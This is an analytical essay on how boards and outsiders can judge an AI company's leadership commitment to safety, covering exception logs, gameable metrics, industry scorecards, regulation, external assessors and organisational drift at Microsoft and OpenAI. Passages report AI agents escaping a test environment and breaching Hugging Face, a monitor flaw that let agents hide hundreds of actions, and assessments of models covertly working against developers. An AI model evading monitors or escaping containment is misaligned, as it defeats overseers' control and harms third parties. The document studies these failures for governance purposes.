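| Email assistant: test for hidden instructions | Head of product | Email engineering manager | 2 June | 9 June | 300 employees only | Finished 8 June |
| Meeting notes: privacy test in German | Head of product | Data lead | 14 April | 7 July, after two renewals | No German-speaking customers | Open |
| Search tool: new red-teaming after a model update | Head of product | Search team lead | 5 May | 2 June | None | Overdue |
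| Support chatbot: monitoring of refunds | Chief executive | Not named | 20 May | No date | Refunds of up to $50 | Open |

The exception recorded for the email assistant is a good example because it lasted a week, exposed few people and required one person to finish the test.

The search tool needs attention first. Its exception expired four weeks ago, and every customer is using a version that nobody has red-teamed. If the release software had enforced the expiry date, the tool would have reverted to the previous model on 2 June, and the search team would probably have found time for red-teaming in May.

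The meeting notes are less urgent because the limit protects the people at risk. But the four-week exception has been extended to twelve weeks, so the company either has nobody who can run the test in German or no longer wants the product in Germany. A third renewal should need approval from someone more senior than the head of product.

The support chatbot's entry has no owner and no end date, so in practice the chief executive has removed the requirement for that product. The $50 limit may make this reasonable. If so, she should change the rule openly and tell the board, because nobody below her is likely to follow up on an exception she granted.

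The log shows that the head of product, who is also responsible for the launch dates, granted three of the four exceptions, so the company should require a second signature on exceptions from the safety staff. The log omits any team that skipped a step without asking, so if the company made 24 releases in this period, a director should ask to see some of the assessments for the other 20.

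## Checking whether the commitment is real

A director can check an executive's promise against the company's own records, for example by reading a sample of safety assessments. Most large developers keep enough records for this. But each record covers only part of what commitment means, and managers can improve several of the figures without making any product safer. Outsiders usually have less information. They rely on published documents, legally required disclosures, and the few assessors the company lets in.

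### Measures inside the company

| Measure | What a good figure suggests | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Safety climate survey | Employees expect support when safety work causes a delay | Risks employees don't know about, and the views of people who distrust the survey or have left |
| Training completion | Employees had time for a course | Whether they learned anything |
| Releases delayed for safety | Executives accepted a cost | Careful teams that never needed a delay, and ordinary software faults relabelled as safety problems |
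| Exceptions granted | Few teams needed to postpone a step | Steps that teams skipped without asking |
| Time taken to answer concerns | Somebody reads the reports | Concerns nobody reported, and whether the answer fixed anything |
| Staff and computing power assigned | Safety teams have the means to work | Requests that executives refused, and safety staff whom managers borrow for product work |

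Climate surveys come closest to measuring buy-in because employees report what management rewards, and researchers have compared the answers with injuries and observed behaviour in physical workplaces. A company average can still hide teams in which people expect trouble for speaking up. If 90 of 100 teams score 4.2 out of 5 and the other ten score 2.0, the average is 3.98. Executives should therefore ask for the lowest team scores as well, although employees in a team of six may suspect that their manager can guess who gave which answers.

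The number of delayed releases is hard to interpret without knowing how often safety and speed conflicted. A director can learn more by asking how many products had a serious unsolved problem in the week before launch, and how many of those launches were delayed. If six products had such a problem and none were delayed, the executives have a poor record, however much they spend on safety staff.

### When managers are paid for the number

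A measure is informative as long as nobody has much reason to influence it. Once managers are rewarded for a good figure, they look for the easiest way to get one, which may have little to do with safety. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who made a similar observation about monetary policy in 1975.

Suppose a manager receives 20 concerns in a quarter. Sixteen are simple and take two days each to answer, and four are serious and take 20 days each to investigate, so her average is 5.6 days. Her bonus now requires an average below five. She could get help with the investigations, or she could reply to the four serious concerns within a day, thank the employees and close the cases without investigating. The second option would lower her average to 1.8 days.

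Even when no bonus depends on it, an easily counted number can distract executives from a danger that is hard to measure. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that BP had relied mainly on injury rates to judge safety at its American refineries. Those rates mostly reflect falls, cuts and similar accidents, so BP could learn little from them about the risk of an explosion. An AI company could make the same mistake if it judges safety by counting completed training courses.

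This creates a difficulty for boards, because tying executives' pay to safety is also one of the clearer ways to show commitment. A board can reduce the problem by reading a sample of cases and using its judgement, rather than a formula, to set the safety part of a bonus. It can also keep climate surveys out of pay decisions, so managers have less reason to coach their teams on the answers. But directors get much of their information from the executives whose bonuses they set, so someone outside management should choose the sample.

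### Two invented companies

The two companies below have the same training record and the same number of releases in a year. After the year ends, each board has an auditor examine ten randomly chosen releases with no recorded exceptions.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who completed safety training | 98% | 98% |
| Releases | 60 | 60 |
| Releases with a recorded exception | 3 | 18 |
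| Releases delayed for safety | 9 | 1 |
| Releases with a skipped step among the ten examined | 4 | 0 |

Company A looks much more committed than Company B if the last row is ignored. It delayed 15% of its releases and granted exceptions for 5%, while Company B granted exceptions for 30% and rarely delayed any, differences that don't appear in the training figures.

If four in ten of Company A's other 57 releases lacked a step, as in the audit, about 23 teams skipped one without asking for an exception. Adding the three recorded exceptions gives about 26 releases, compared with 18 at Company B. Company A may have few recorded exceptions because its managers dislike granting them and its teams have learned not to ask.

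Ten releases are a small sample, though. A rough 95% range for the total is 10 to 45 releases at Company A and 18 to 31 at Company B. These ranges overlap, so a reader can't conclude that Company A skips more steps. She can conclude that Company A's exception log is incomplete and that Company B's managers would rather postpone a safety step than a launch. The table doesn't cover how dangerous the products were or which steps the teams missed, so she can't use it to tell which company's products are safer. Before giving Company A credit for its nine delays, she should also ask whether any affected a launch that mattered to the business.

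### Scoring what companies write

Outsiders can't usually get figures like these, so several groups have graded what companies publish. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frontier safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each framework on each criterion, they published the score, their reasoning and any supporting quotations. The criteria included tone from the top, risk culture and speak-up culture, which means staff can raise concerns without punishment.

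Anthropic, xAI and G42 (a technology group in Abu Dhabi) each scored 50% on tone from the top, while Meta and Google DeepMind each scored 10%. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best practice among its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores aren't just the result of an impossible standard. The gap between this hypothetical company's score and the median was widest for governance, at 75% compared with 20%.

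A company could quickly raise its score for tone by adding a paragraph about its leaders' values, and a company with a good culture could score low because it didn't describe that culture in a document about dangerous capabilities. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that written commitments may not match practice, that they scored the presence of commitments rather than their quality, and that scoring is partly subjective. Three of them, Campos, Murray and Papadatos, also helped write the risk management framework behind the criteria, so the scores partly reflect how far companies share its approach.

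Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, so their frameworks gave no sign that anyone inside the company was responsible for checking whether teams followed them. Outsiders can compare a written commitment with the company's later conduct and with later versions of the same document. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments between versions without a clear justification.

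### The Summer 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, tries to grade companies on their conduct as well as their documents. For the governance and accountability grades in the Summer 2026 index, its panel considered each company's structure, whistleblowing policy and treatment of people who had raised concerns. Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C− and Meta a D+. Alibaba Cloud got a D−, and Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

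xAI therefore shared the top score among the five companies named above for what it wrote about tone, and failed on governance. Google DeepMind did badly on tone and comparatively well on governance. The two exercises measured different things at different times, so neither result disproves the other. But anyone who used the tone scores to predict the governance grades would have been badly wrong about xAI.

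Meta's case shows why conduct matters. The reviewers thought its whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but that the company undermined it by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. They also concluded that leaders' reassuring public messages at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. This suggests that leaders' tone is weak evidence of their commitment, although a company can oppose a particular bill for reasons unrelated to safety.

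The index has weaknesses. Each of the seven reviewers decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute published only the averages of their grades, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. Only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, and those that didn't may get lower grades than their practices deserve. The evidence also stops at 3 June 2026, so OpenAI's C doesn't reflect the attack on Hugging Face in July, the training pauses that followed or the dismissals in October.

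### What outside rules ask of leaders

Laws and standards can require companies to do some of this checking. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, to assess and reduce those models' risks. They can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice, and signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the Code's criteria, as Stelling and colleagues explain. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but a company that doesn't sign must satisfy the Act in another way. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

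Signatories to the Code's safety chapter agree to divide responsibility for systemic risk. The board or one of its committees oversees the work, and executives answer for the risks in their own areas. A separate executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, and auditors check the result. The monitoring executive must not run the activities that create the risk, such as research or product development. OpenAI's safety department reports to an executive who is also responsible for research, so the company would need to give the monitoring role to someone else.

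Leaders who sign also agree to provide enough staff, money, information and computing power, and to promote a healthy risk culture. The Code's examples of such a culture include leaders who explain the framework to staff, reporting channels that people use, and anonymous surveys in which staff are comfortable raising concerns. A regulator can easily check that a survey took place, but if a good result helps the company show that it complies, managers have a reason to influence the answers, just as they would if their bonuses depended on the result.

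ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a voluntary international standard for how organisations manage AI. To meet it, senior managers must set an AI policy, provide resources, assign responsibilities, build the requirements into ordinary business processes and review the results at planned intervals. An accredited auditor can certify that a company meets the standard. The certificate is evidence that a management system exists and operates, but it doesn't establish that a particular model is safe or that an executive would delay its launch.

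The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in the same year, also as voluntary guidance. The governance section recommends that executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk and that organisations encourage a safety-first mindset. NIST doesn't certify companies against the framework, so a company can claim to follow it without anyone having checked.

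Customers can make either document binding by writing it into a contract. California's SB 53 also gives such standards some indirect legal force, because the largest developers must publish how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks and then comply with those frameworks. Companies are still largely free to decide how much to promise.

### The White House accord

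On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord created no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding".

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the accord. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the controls work, and work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee must receive their reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems they find. On paper, this gives directors a second source of information that does not go through product managers.

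The companies did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The quoted clause on auditors also does not cover payment or publication. A company could therefore keep its promise while choosing and paying its own auditor and showing the report only to its directors. Companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, but investors can read the auditors' opinion, and the law regulates the profession. The signatories did write that it might make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology develops.

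### The assessors inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, describes what such an arrangement might look like.

OpenAI gave four outside organisations access. Apollo Research has six people on site for four months to examine whether models covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's monitoring would detect this. METR is studying misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire is analysing the internal workings of models during training. OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the accord.

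The assessors can see much that outsiders normally can't, including unreleased models, training data and monitoring records. But Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by Transluce, states that Transluce's access is not comparable to that. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. If employees who are not on an approved list contact Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

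These limits matter more for judging leaders than for judging models. An assessor can test a model without reading anyone's messages, but evidence that a manager pressed a team to finish early is most likely to be in those messages or to come from an employee OpenAI didn't choose. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but these terms come from Apollo's announcement.

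Transluce takes no payment for its six-week pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs, provides devices and workspace, and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Even an unpaid assessor may hesitate to publish harsh findings if it hopes to be invited back. Goodfire looks less independent than Transluce, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi compares Goodfire's role to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

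The terms for publishing evaluators' findings have improved since the summer. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* (Soni and Mehraj) describes an earlier exercise in which METR and the safety group Redwood Research found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive details, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

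Apollo can now explain how any redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI can't request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though the board's Safety and Security Committee will receive its full findings. Transluce will also report which requests for access OpenAI refused. These refusals may be better evidence of the executives' commitment than the test results, because someone at OpenAI decided on each one.

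Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but less sense for a finding that executives ignored a warning, because a patch can't correct that.

thezvi objects that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The assessors could find that the monitoring works and still not know whether an executive would delay a launch if it didn't. A follow-on assessment that OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out in early 2027 comes closer to that question. It would last about eight weeks and include information on how test results affect release decisions, though the two sides have not settled the details.

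## Why commitment weakens over time

An outside assessor who spends eight weeks at a company can learn how its leaders treat safety during those weeks, but the leaders may treat it differently two years later. Their commitment is more likely to weaken through small decisions that each seem reasonable at the time than through an announced change in priorities.

### How a careful company becomes less careful

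Competition affects the schedule first. A competitor releases a model, customers compare the two products, and the sales staff ask when their own company will respond. Executives who would never cancel a safety test may agree to shorten it by a tenth. If nothing goes wrong, the next negotiation starts from the shorter test. After six such cuts, a 20-day test takes fewer than 11 days (20 × 0.9⁶), even though nobody proposed halving it.

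Shortcuts come to seem safe because no one sees the harm a company avoids. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how this happened before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, after a rubber seal failed in the cold. Engineers had found damage to the seals after earlier flights, but because those flights had returned safely, people gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people depart from a standard, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes the new standard. Kroll and colleagues stress that she traced the disaster to social and economic conditions as well as to the seal, and that some people at NASA and its contractors had known about the risk.

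The engineers' mistake is easy to make because a clean record is some evidence of safety, though much weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that skipping a certain test causes a disaster in one release out of 200. A company that skips it for 20 releases still has about a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster (0.995²⁰). An executive who initially thought the test was equally likely to be useless or to prevent disasters at this rate should still give the second possibility about a 47% chance after 20 releases without a disaster. She will probably feel much surer than this that the test is useless. Running a test that works can also mislead her, because engineers fix the problems it finds before release and she sees only the delay.

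Past success is even weaker evidence when conditions change. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's good record in a military tanker was enough to justify using it in the 737 MAX. The airliner's version had important differences, which nobody explained to pilots, and fatal accidents followed. An AI developer reasons similarly if it assumes that a test environment that contained the last model will contain a more capable one.

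Growth also reduces the share of employees who were there for a company's earlier safety lessons. If 200 employees go through a stand-down and the company then doubles in size every year, those 200 make up at most a quarter of the staff two years later. New employees learn from the people who sit near them, who are often new themselves. They may learn to fill in the assessment form without hearing about the accident that led the company to write it.

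A reorganisation can remove, in a day, knowledge that a safety team never wrote down, such as which test gives false reassurance. When the company splits up the team, managers reassign the documented duties and overlook the others. A year later, somebody proposes dropping a step to save time, and nobody in the meeting remembers why it exists.

Promotion gradually changes who makes the decisions, because a manager's record shows the launches she completed but not the accidents she prevented. Suppose half of a company's managers would delay a launch over a serious doubt, and they have a 20% chance of promotion at each level while the others have 30%. Two levels up, the careful managers hold about 31% of the posts. This happens without anyone choosing to promote careless people, because the company rewards results and some managers get them by taking risks.

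Safety staff have to argue for each delay against colleagues who are under all these pressures. When they lose, they do the shortened test in the evening and take on the work of whoever resigned. Some burn out and leave too, which adds to the load on the rest. Those who objected most strongly may leave first, so there is less opposition to the next shortcut.

When safety practice declines at a real company, it is hard to tell which of these causes led to the decline, because a race with a competitor can also bring rapid hiring, reorganisations and tired staff.

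### Microsoft from 2002 to 2024

In 2002, Microsoft put security ahead of new features and paused Windows development to focus on it. In 2023, hackers whom investigators linked to the Chinese government broke into the Microsoft-hosted email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations. They read the mail of the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone.

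The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. The Board, a US body of government officials and private experts, interviewed 20 organisations and had Microsoft's full cooperation.

The hackers could forge logins because they had obtained a signing key, a secret code that Microsoft's systems use to certify that a login is genuine. Companies regularly replace such keys so that a stolen one soon stops working. Microsoft had created this one in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021.

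| Safeguard | Its state before the intrusion | What the Board thought it would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Regular replacement of keys | Microsoft stopped replacing them by hand in 2021, after a large cloud outage, and had not finished an automatic system | The 2016 key would not have worked in 2023 |
| Alerts about old keys | Missing | Staff could have retired the key in time |
| Separation of consumer and business accounts | An error let a consumer key open business mailboxes | No government department or other business customer would have lost email |
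| Detection of forged logins | Missing for logins that Microsoft's own system could not have produced | Microsoft would probably have stopped or noticed the attack itself |
| Checks on acquired companies | In 2021 Microsoft connected a compromised laptop from a newly acquired company to its network | Unclear, because Microsoft never established how the hackers got the key |

Security staff at the State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion, using an alert they had built on a log that Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence.

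Microsoft's public account of the theft was also wrong. In September 2023 the company published a likely explanation, then found it had no evidence for the central claim. It told the Board in November that the account was inaccurate but corrected it only in March 2024, after the Board asked repeatedly. Microsoft argued that the errors were "not material". The Board disagreed, because customers who believed Microsoft had found the cause could not judge their own risk.

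Of the causes described above, normalisation of deviance best fits the case of the old key. An outage had just shown that replacing keys could disrupt service, while an old key did no visible harm, so the pause could continue for two years without anybody feeling an urgent need to end it. Microsoft says that strengthening the consumer key systems proved unexpectedly difficult, which accounts for a delay but not for the lack of even an alert for old keys. Normalisation of deviance is still an inference, because the Board did not use Vaughan's term and its findings don't record what the engineers believed during those two years.

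The laptop case fits the problem of a company growing faster than its checks, although the growth here came from an acquisition, not from hiring too quickly. The Board said only that the case raised questions about how Microsoft examines the companies it buys.

There is little evidence for the other causes. The Board wrote that Microsoft needed a culture in which "financial or other go-to-market factors" did not undermine security, but it did not link any of these lapses to a competitor's product. Duo reports that Microsoft transformed its security organisation more than once after 2002, but no public evidence shows that the people who understood the keys left as a result. None of the Board's seven reasons for its finding concerns promotion or burnout.

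Microsoft may have kept much of its old discipline but failed to extend it to new work, so some of this may not have been decline. The 2002 reform was mainly about writing secure software, while the failures in 2023 came from running a cloud service, a business that grew mostly after the reform. CRN's *Microsoft Slammed By U.S. Board Over Cloud Email Breach* quotes the Board's harsher conclusion that the company had "drifted away from this ethos", referring to Bill Gates's 2002 memo. Both descriptions are probably right about different safeguards. Microsoft had replaced its keys and then stopped, which is a lapse, but nothing in the Board's findings suggests that it ever had the missing alerts.

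Investigators tend to find a bad culture after a disaster because they already know the outcome. The Board partly guarded against this by comparing Microsoft with other large cloud providers. Those providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked, so bad luck alone doesn't explain why the hackers succeeded.

The decline was not permanent either. Robert Joyce, a member of the Board, wrote in April 2024 that he had seen Microsoft make a significant effort to improve its basic security (Joyce, 2024, *Cyber Safety Review Board*). By then the Secure Future Initiative was under way. The Board also wanted executives to consider putting security ahead of new features again, which GeekWire compared to reviving the 2002 programme. But Microsoft's leaders acted both times after attackers had exposed serious weaknesses, so the company seems to have needed a public failure to restore its commitment.

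### OpenAI's safety teams

In 2023, OpenAI created two of its best-known safety teams, Superalignment and Preparedness. Superalignment was the team behind the computing pledge. The Decoder reported that Preparedness would test the most capable models for dangers such as cyberattacks and assistance with biological weapons.

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team the same month. He complained that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). According to Fortune (2025), he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leadership. Days after he left, OpenAI said in a statement for an AI summit in Seoul that safety work had always happened across the company and that its investment in this work would only increase.

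Commercial pressure is the most likely cause here. Leike, who ran the team, said that products had come first, and other insiders said that leaders had refused the team the computing power it asked for. But Leike named no competitor whose release had changed the company's priorities. A research leader who has lost an argument over resources may also give a one-sided account of it. OpenAI's statement doesn't directly address his claim, since a company can spend more on safety overall and still give it less weight when it conflicts with a launch.

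In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained. He did not think those who left had coordinated, and described them as "individually giving up". If the total amount of work stayed the same, each remaining person had nearly twice as much to do.

This is the strongest public evidence of burnout at OpenAI, but it is weak, because people who give up on changing a company may be disillusioned rather than exhausted. Kokotajlo was also a critic of the company, and his count leaves out staff elsewhere in the company who did some safety work, a group that OpenAI would say includes most of its other employees. Losing almost half the specialists would still remove a great deal of knowledge, whatever their reasons for leaving.

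In April 2025 The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who led this work, replied that automation had let the company strike "a good balance". Competition and better tools would both shorten reviews. To tell which was responsible, an outsider would have to know whether the short reviews found as many serious problems as the long ones. Running both on the same model might show this.

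*OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, from the Italian news agency Adnkronos, lists two more teams that OpenAI dissolved, AGI Readiness and then, in early 2026, Mission Alignment. The agency argues that the closures can hardly be an organisational coincidence. They may well share a cause, but a list of closed teams doesn't show what it is. A company may close a team because its members have finished their work, because a manager wants the work nearer to product development, or because executives have lost interest. The record does not show which of these, if any, ended Mission Alignment.

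### The reorganisation of July 2026

OpenAI came closer to naming a cause when it explained the next change. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) describes the memo in which Mark Chen told staff that the safety teams would report to Amelia Glaese. He wrote that OpenAI was training models at a much faster rate, that release cycles had become much shorter, and that the company therefore had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before".

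Involving safety staff earlier, as Chen intended, may well strengthen safety, but his memo is good evidence that the pace of releases had strained the existing process. The memo doesn't mention competitors, though OpenAI had reason to watch them. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) relays reports that Anthropic's annual revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May, while OpenAI's rose from $24 billion to about $40 billion by August.

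Heidecke left in the same reorganisation, and Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. Heidecke had held the job since 2024, when Lilian Weng left to co-found another company, so it had three holders in about two years. Jain had already led safety teams at OpenAI, so she probably knew the process well. PYMNTS does not report why Heidecke left.

In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and moved its responsibilities to senior staff in existing teams. An OpenAI spokesperson told ETV Bharat that the company had not disbanded the team and had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain.

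Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* that nobody disputes the division of responsibilities by subject. Nobody appears to have lost a job, and the newspaper has not withdrawn its report. The argument may therefore be mostly about whether three groups with one head still make a team. For safety, it matters more whether anyone is responsible for noticing dangers that cross the three subjects, such as a model using its hacking skills during an experiment on self-improvement. Jain or the Safety Advisory Group might do this, but OpenAI didn't specify in its reply.

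OpenAI's reported disbanding of its Preparedness team is clearly an example of the risks of reorganisation, whichever account is right. According to Adnkronos, the team's head had joined from Anthropic only in February and has now moved to work on AI systems that improve themselves. The motive is less certain. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* links the change to preparations to sell shares to the public, after Altman had asked employees to give up "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. If OpenAI's leaders saw catastrophic risk as a side quest, that would be strong evidence of weaker commitment, but no published account establishes that they did.

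### After the attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July exposed weaknesses in how OpenAI supervised its research. Experimental AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems over about two and a half days. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI has said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Microsoft also learned from a customer that its systems had been breached. Both companies had too little monitoring where their staff assumed they were safe.

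OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. The company said highly capable agents could now get around technical controls if safeguards were inadequate. It promised better isolated test environments and significantly more resources for intervening early.

The July reorganisation is a poor explanation for the attack. News of it appeared on 10 July and the attack began the next day, so the supervision that failed must have been set up earlier. The reported end of the Preparedness team came after the attack began. This timing somewhat supports OpenAI's view that the old structure needed changing, though it doesn't show that the new one is better.

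California alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other companies' resources. It also alleges that OpenAI has told the state about more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are self-reported cases, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

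A long series of small escapes without serious consequences could easily lead to the normalisation of deviance, because staff who have seen 30 harmless escapes may treat the 31st as routine. The public record does not show how many of the 80 cases came before July, who knew about them at the time or what those people concluded, so it is unclear whether this happened at OpenAI. Staff may instead have missed the signs because nobody was watching, in which case they could not have become used to the escapes.

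David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October and described its culture in an essay in *The Atlantic*. According to *The Indian Express*, he had spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. He objected to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. He argued that the time for trial and error had passed and that AI needed safeguards closer to those in aviation and nuclear power.

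Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him describing a company that "sprints from one launch to the next" and an approach to safety that begins with "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise. He connected this to people who had succeeded through extreme confidence. OpenAI replied that it was working more with outside evaluators, improving its monitoring, and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. It also said that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, and that it had done both in the previous two months.

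Robinson's essay ties the problem to the pace of launches and to the confidence that follows past success. His experience of 12 launches makes him a valuable witness, but he describes the culture and doesn't claim to measure how it changed. OpenAI may have been just as optimistic in 2023, when its models could do less damage. In that case, its commitment would have stayed the same while the risk grew, which would be equally dangerous but would need a different remedy.

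California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company had broken the state's unfair competition law and created a public nuisance. The state says OpenAI did not follow its internal policies, continued tests despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak, and misled the public about them. It blames a culture that puts growth first and accuses the company of obstructing the state's investigation.

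OpenAI disputes this. In Gulf News' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, a spokesman describes an extensive and transparent effort to understand what its models had done, and says the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a challenge every major AI developer has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

If OpenAI is right that every major developer has the same problem, its own culture is a less complete explanation. Competition would affect all of these companies and could have led each of them to test too quickly. Containing such agents may also be very difficult, even for a patient company. The complaint can't show which explanation is right, and a state suing one company has little reason to find out.

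Departures at Anthropic suggest that the pressure extends beyond OpenAI. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety research team there, resigned with a letter that Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* calls cryptic. He did not explain exactly why he was leaving, but wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to "truly let our values govern our actions".

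OpenAI's record from 2023 to 2026 is therefore mixed. The company closed or divided several safety teams and lost many of their leaders, but it also gave its advisory committee a larger role and accepted expensive pauses after the attack. It has not published regular surveys of its safety climate, so outsiders have no direct measure of how that climate has changed since 2023.

### What might slow the decline

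Legal duties have an advantage over internal measures because they also bind a company's competitors. An executive who fears losing customers during a three-week test has less to fear if the law requires competitors to run it too. Legal duties also stay in force after the executive who believed in them leaves. OpenAI describes some of its internal safety practices as going beyond current legal requirements, and those are the ones its leaders could drop most easily under pressure.

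But the penalties have to be large enough to matter. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court found 80 violations by each of the two named companies, the penalties would total $400,000, or about five minutes of revenue at the reported rate of $40 billion a year. The court could count violations differently. It could also order OpenAI to change its testing or surrender profits, which would probably have much more effect.

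Public oversight can also lapse. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which found Microsoft's security culture inadequate, could only make recommendations to the company. In January 2025 the US government dismissed the Board's members, so they could not check as a body whether the culture had improved.

Independent directors can help if they look for safeguards that have quietly stopped. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that Microsoft's directors and chief executive publish a plan for reform with specific dates, and that the chief executive hold senior officers to it. A simpler measure would be an annual list of every safety step that the company has paused, shortened or postponed since the year before. Microsoft's pause in replacing keys was in effect an open-ended exception. It would have appeared on the list in both 2021 and 2022, and someone would have had to justify it each year.

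Directors can also become used to risk after several successful years. They would need the power to have someone outside management check the list and to order the work to resume. A director with a large personal stake in the next launch is a poor choice for this job.

A protected budget mainly helps with overwork and with the gradual shortening of tests. The company should tie the budget to the workload, because a team of fixed size falls behind as the number of releases grows. OpenAI's computing pledge showed that announcing a share of resources doesn't protect it. Someone outside the product organisation has to be able to see the spending and object when managers take the money for something else.

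Succession planning takes less effort. Before a company closes or divides a safety team, its members can list everything they do, including informal work, and managers can name one person to take over each item. The old and new owners can then do one release together. The team should also write down the reason for each rule, preferably with the incident that led to it, so that a manager who wants to drop the rule in three years knows what it was for. OpenAI says it has named leaders for each area of risk, which covers a good part of this, but not the work that doesn't fit into one area.

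Repeated training addresses rapid hiring and, if it covers near misses, the false confidence that comes from a clean record. Kroll and colleagues recommend that organisations examine themselves critically after near misses as well as accidents. A company could teach each new group of employees about its own recent near misses. OpenAI's 80 cases would provide plenty of material. Nobody knows how often staff need such training, because the trials with factory supervisors followed workers for months rather than years.

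None of these measures changes whom the company promotes. Executives could ask every candidate for a senior post to describe a launch they delayed or a feature they removed because of a safety concern, and check the answer with the safety staff involved. This would cost almost nothing and could start with the next round of promotions. Ambitious managers would soon make sure they had an example, and some would have to delay a launch to get one.
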